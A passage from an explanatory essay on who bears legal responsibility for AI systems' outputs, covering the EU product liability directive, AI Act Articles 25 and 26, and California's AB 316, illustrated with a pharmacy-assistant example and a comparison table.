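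The directive also helps customers who can't tell what went wrong. Once a customer has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can make the company disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to. The court must also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the customer has shown that it is at least likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but this is harder if it can't show what its servers were doing, so hosts and operators have a reason to keep good records.

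### Duties that depend on control in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies before anyone is harmed. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to rank job applicants. Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A company that uses a system in its professional work is a deployer. A pharmacy could be either or both. The Act also uses the term "operator", which covers providers, deployers and several others.

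Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first becomes the provider, even if it hasn't changed the model's weights.

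The chatbot's original provider must then give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give. These rules could close some of the gaps that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry about, in which one party understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it.

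Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system is dangerous. Deployers must also make sure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent" that they control the data. They have to keep only the automatic logs under their control, usually for at least six months.

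Suppose the pharmacy's assistant were high-risk and another company had provided it. The pharmacy would have no duty regarding the customer's wording, but it would have some duty regarding the page in version C if it had chosen that page. The Act doesn't define control over data, and the pharmacy could object that strangers write the page. On a sensible reading, though, the pharmacy controls whether the assistant uses the page, so it should check that the page is suitable. The other requests in the batch aren't input data in any ordinary sense, and Article 26 doesn't make the pharmacy responsible for them.

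This matches duties to powers more closely than the liability directive does. It also gives deployers a reason to avoid control, since a pharmacy that lets the provider choose all the sources has less data to check. But the pharmacy would still have to monitor the assistant and stop using it if it appeared dangerous.

These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies should check the Act's current text before relying on either set of dates.

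### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars one version of the claim that nobody was in control. Someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend themselves in court by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the text. The law clearly covers the developer and the pharmacy, but it is less clear whether a host that only rents out computers has "used" the AI.

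The ban, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", leaves defendants many other defences. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* lists evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In version B, the pharmacy could still argue that it could not have foreseen the fault, or that the host was mostly to blame.

AB 316 therefore rules out only part of Matthias's argument. A defendant can't argue that the machine acted by itself and that no human should answer for it. But if a customer sues for carelessness, the defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the output. In version A, the pharmacy could argue that it had made such errors acceptably rare, which is a claim about its own conduct.

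If the pharmacy, the developer and the host all blame one another, the court has to compare their faults, because the law doesn't specify which of them is liable. If all three took reasonable care, a customer who sues only for negligence may get nothing, although a claim under the EU directive could still succeed.

### Power over the result and power over a part

| Rule | What decides the matter | Whom it concerns | What makes little or no difference |
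|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office on prompts | Whether the user determined the expression | User | Effort and number of attempts |
| *Li v Liu* | Whether the user shaped the image to fit a conception | User | Details that the model filled in |
| *GEMA v OpenAI* | Whose choices shaped the content | OpenAI | A simple request from a user |
| EU product liability | Who made or branded the product, approved its parts or could update it | Manufacturers and some suppliers | Whether the company could see the fault |
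| AI Act, Article 25 | Name, substantial modification or new purpose | New provider | Who trained the model |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Professional use, and control over data and logs | Deployer | Control over weights and servers |
| AB 316 | Whether the defence blames the AI's autonomy | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | How autonomous the system was |

The copyright rulings concern power over the result, which is close to what philosophers and engineers mean by control but is difficult to prove. Allen would have to show how 624 prompts affected an image, and OpenAI would have to show that a user, rather than its model, supplied the words of a song.

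The liability directive and Article 26 mostly concern power over a part, such as a connected service, an update or a set of data. A customer can prove this much more easily than power over the output itself, because contracts and release records show who approved a component and who could replace it. However, this approach can make a company liable for a result that it could not change at the time.

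Some rules don't depend on control. Under the directive, an importer can be liable for a defective product from outside the EU even if it never worked on the software. If nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the customer's request. Article 25 similarly makes a company the provider of a high-risk system because the system carries the company's name. Although an importer can't retrain a model, it can refuse to import one if the developer won't share the test results.
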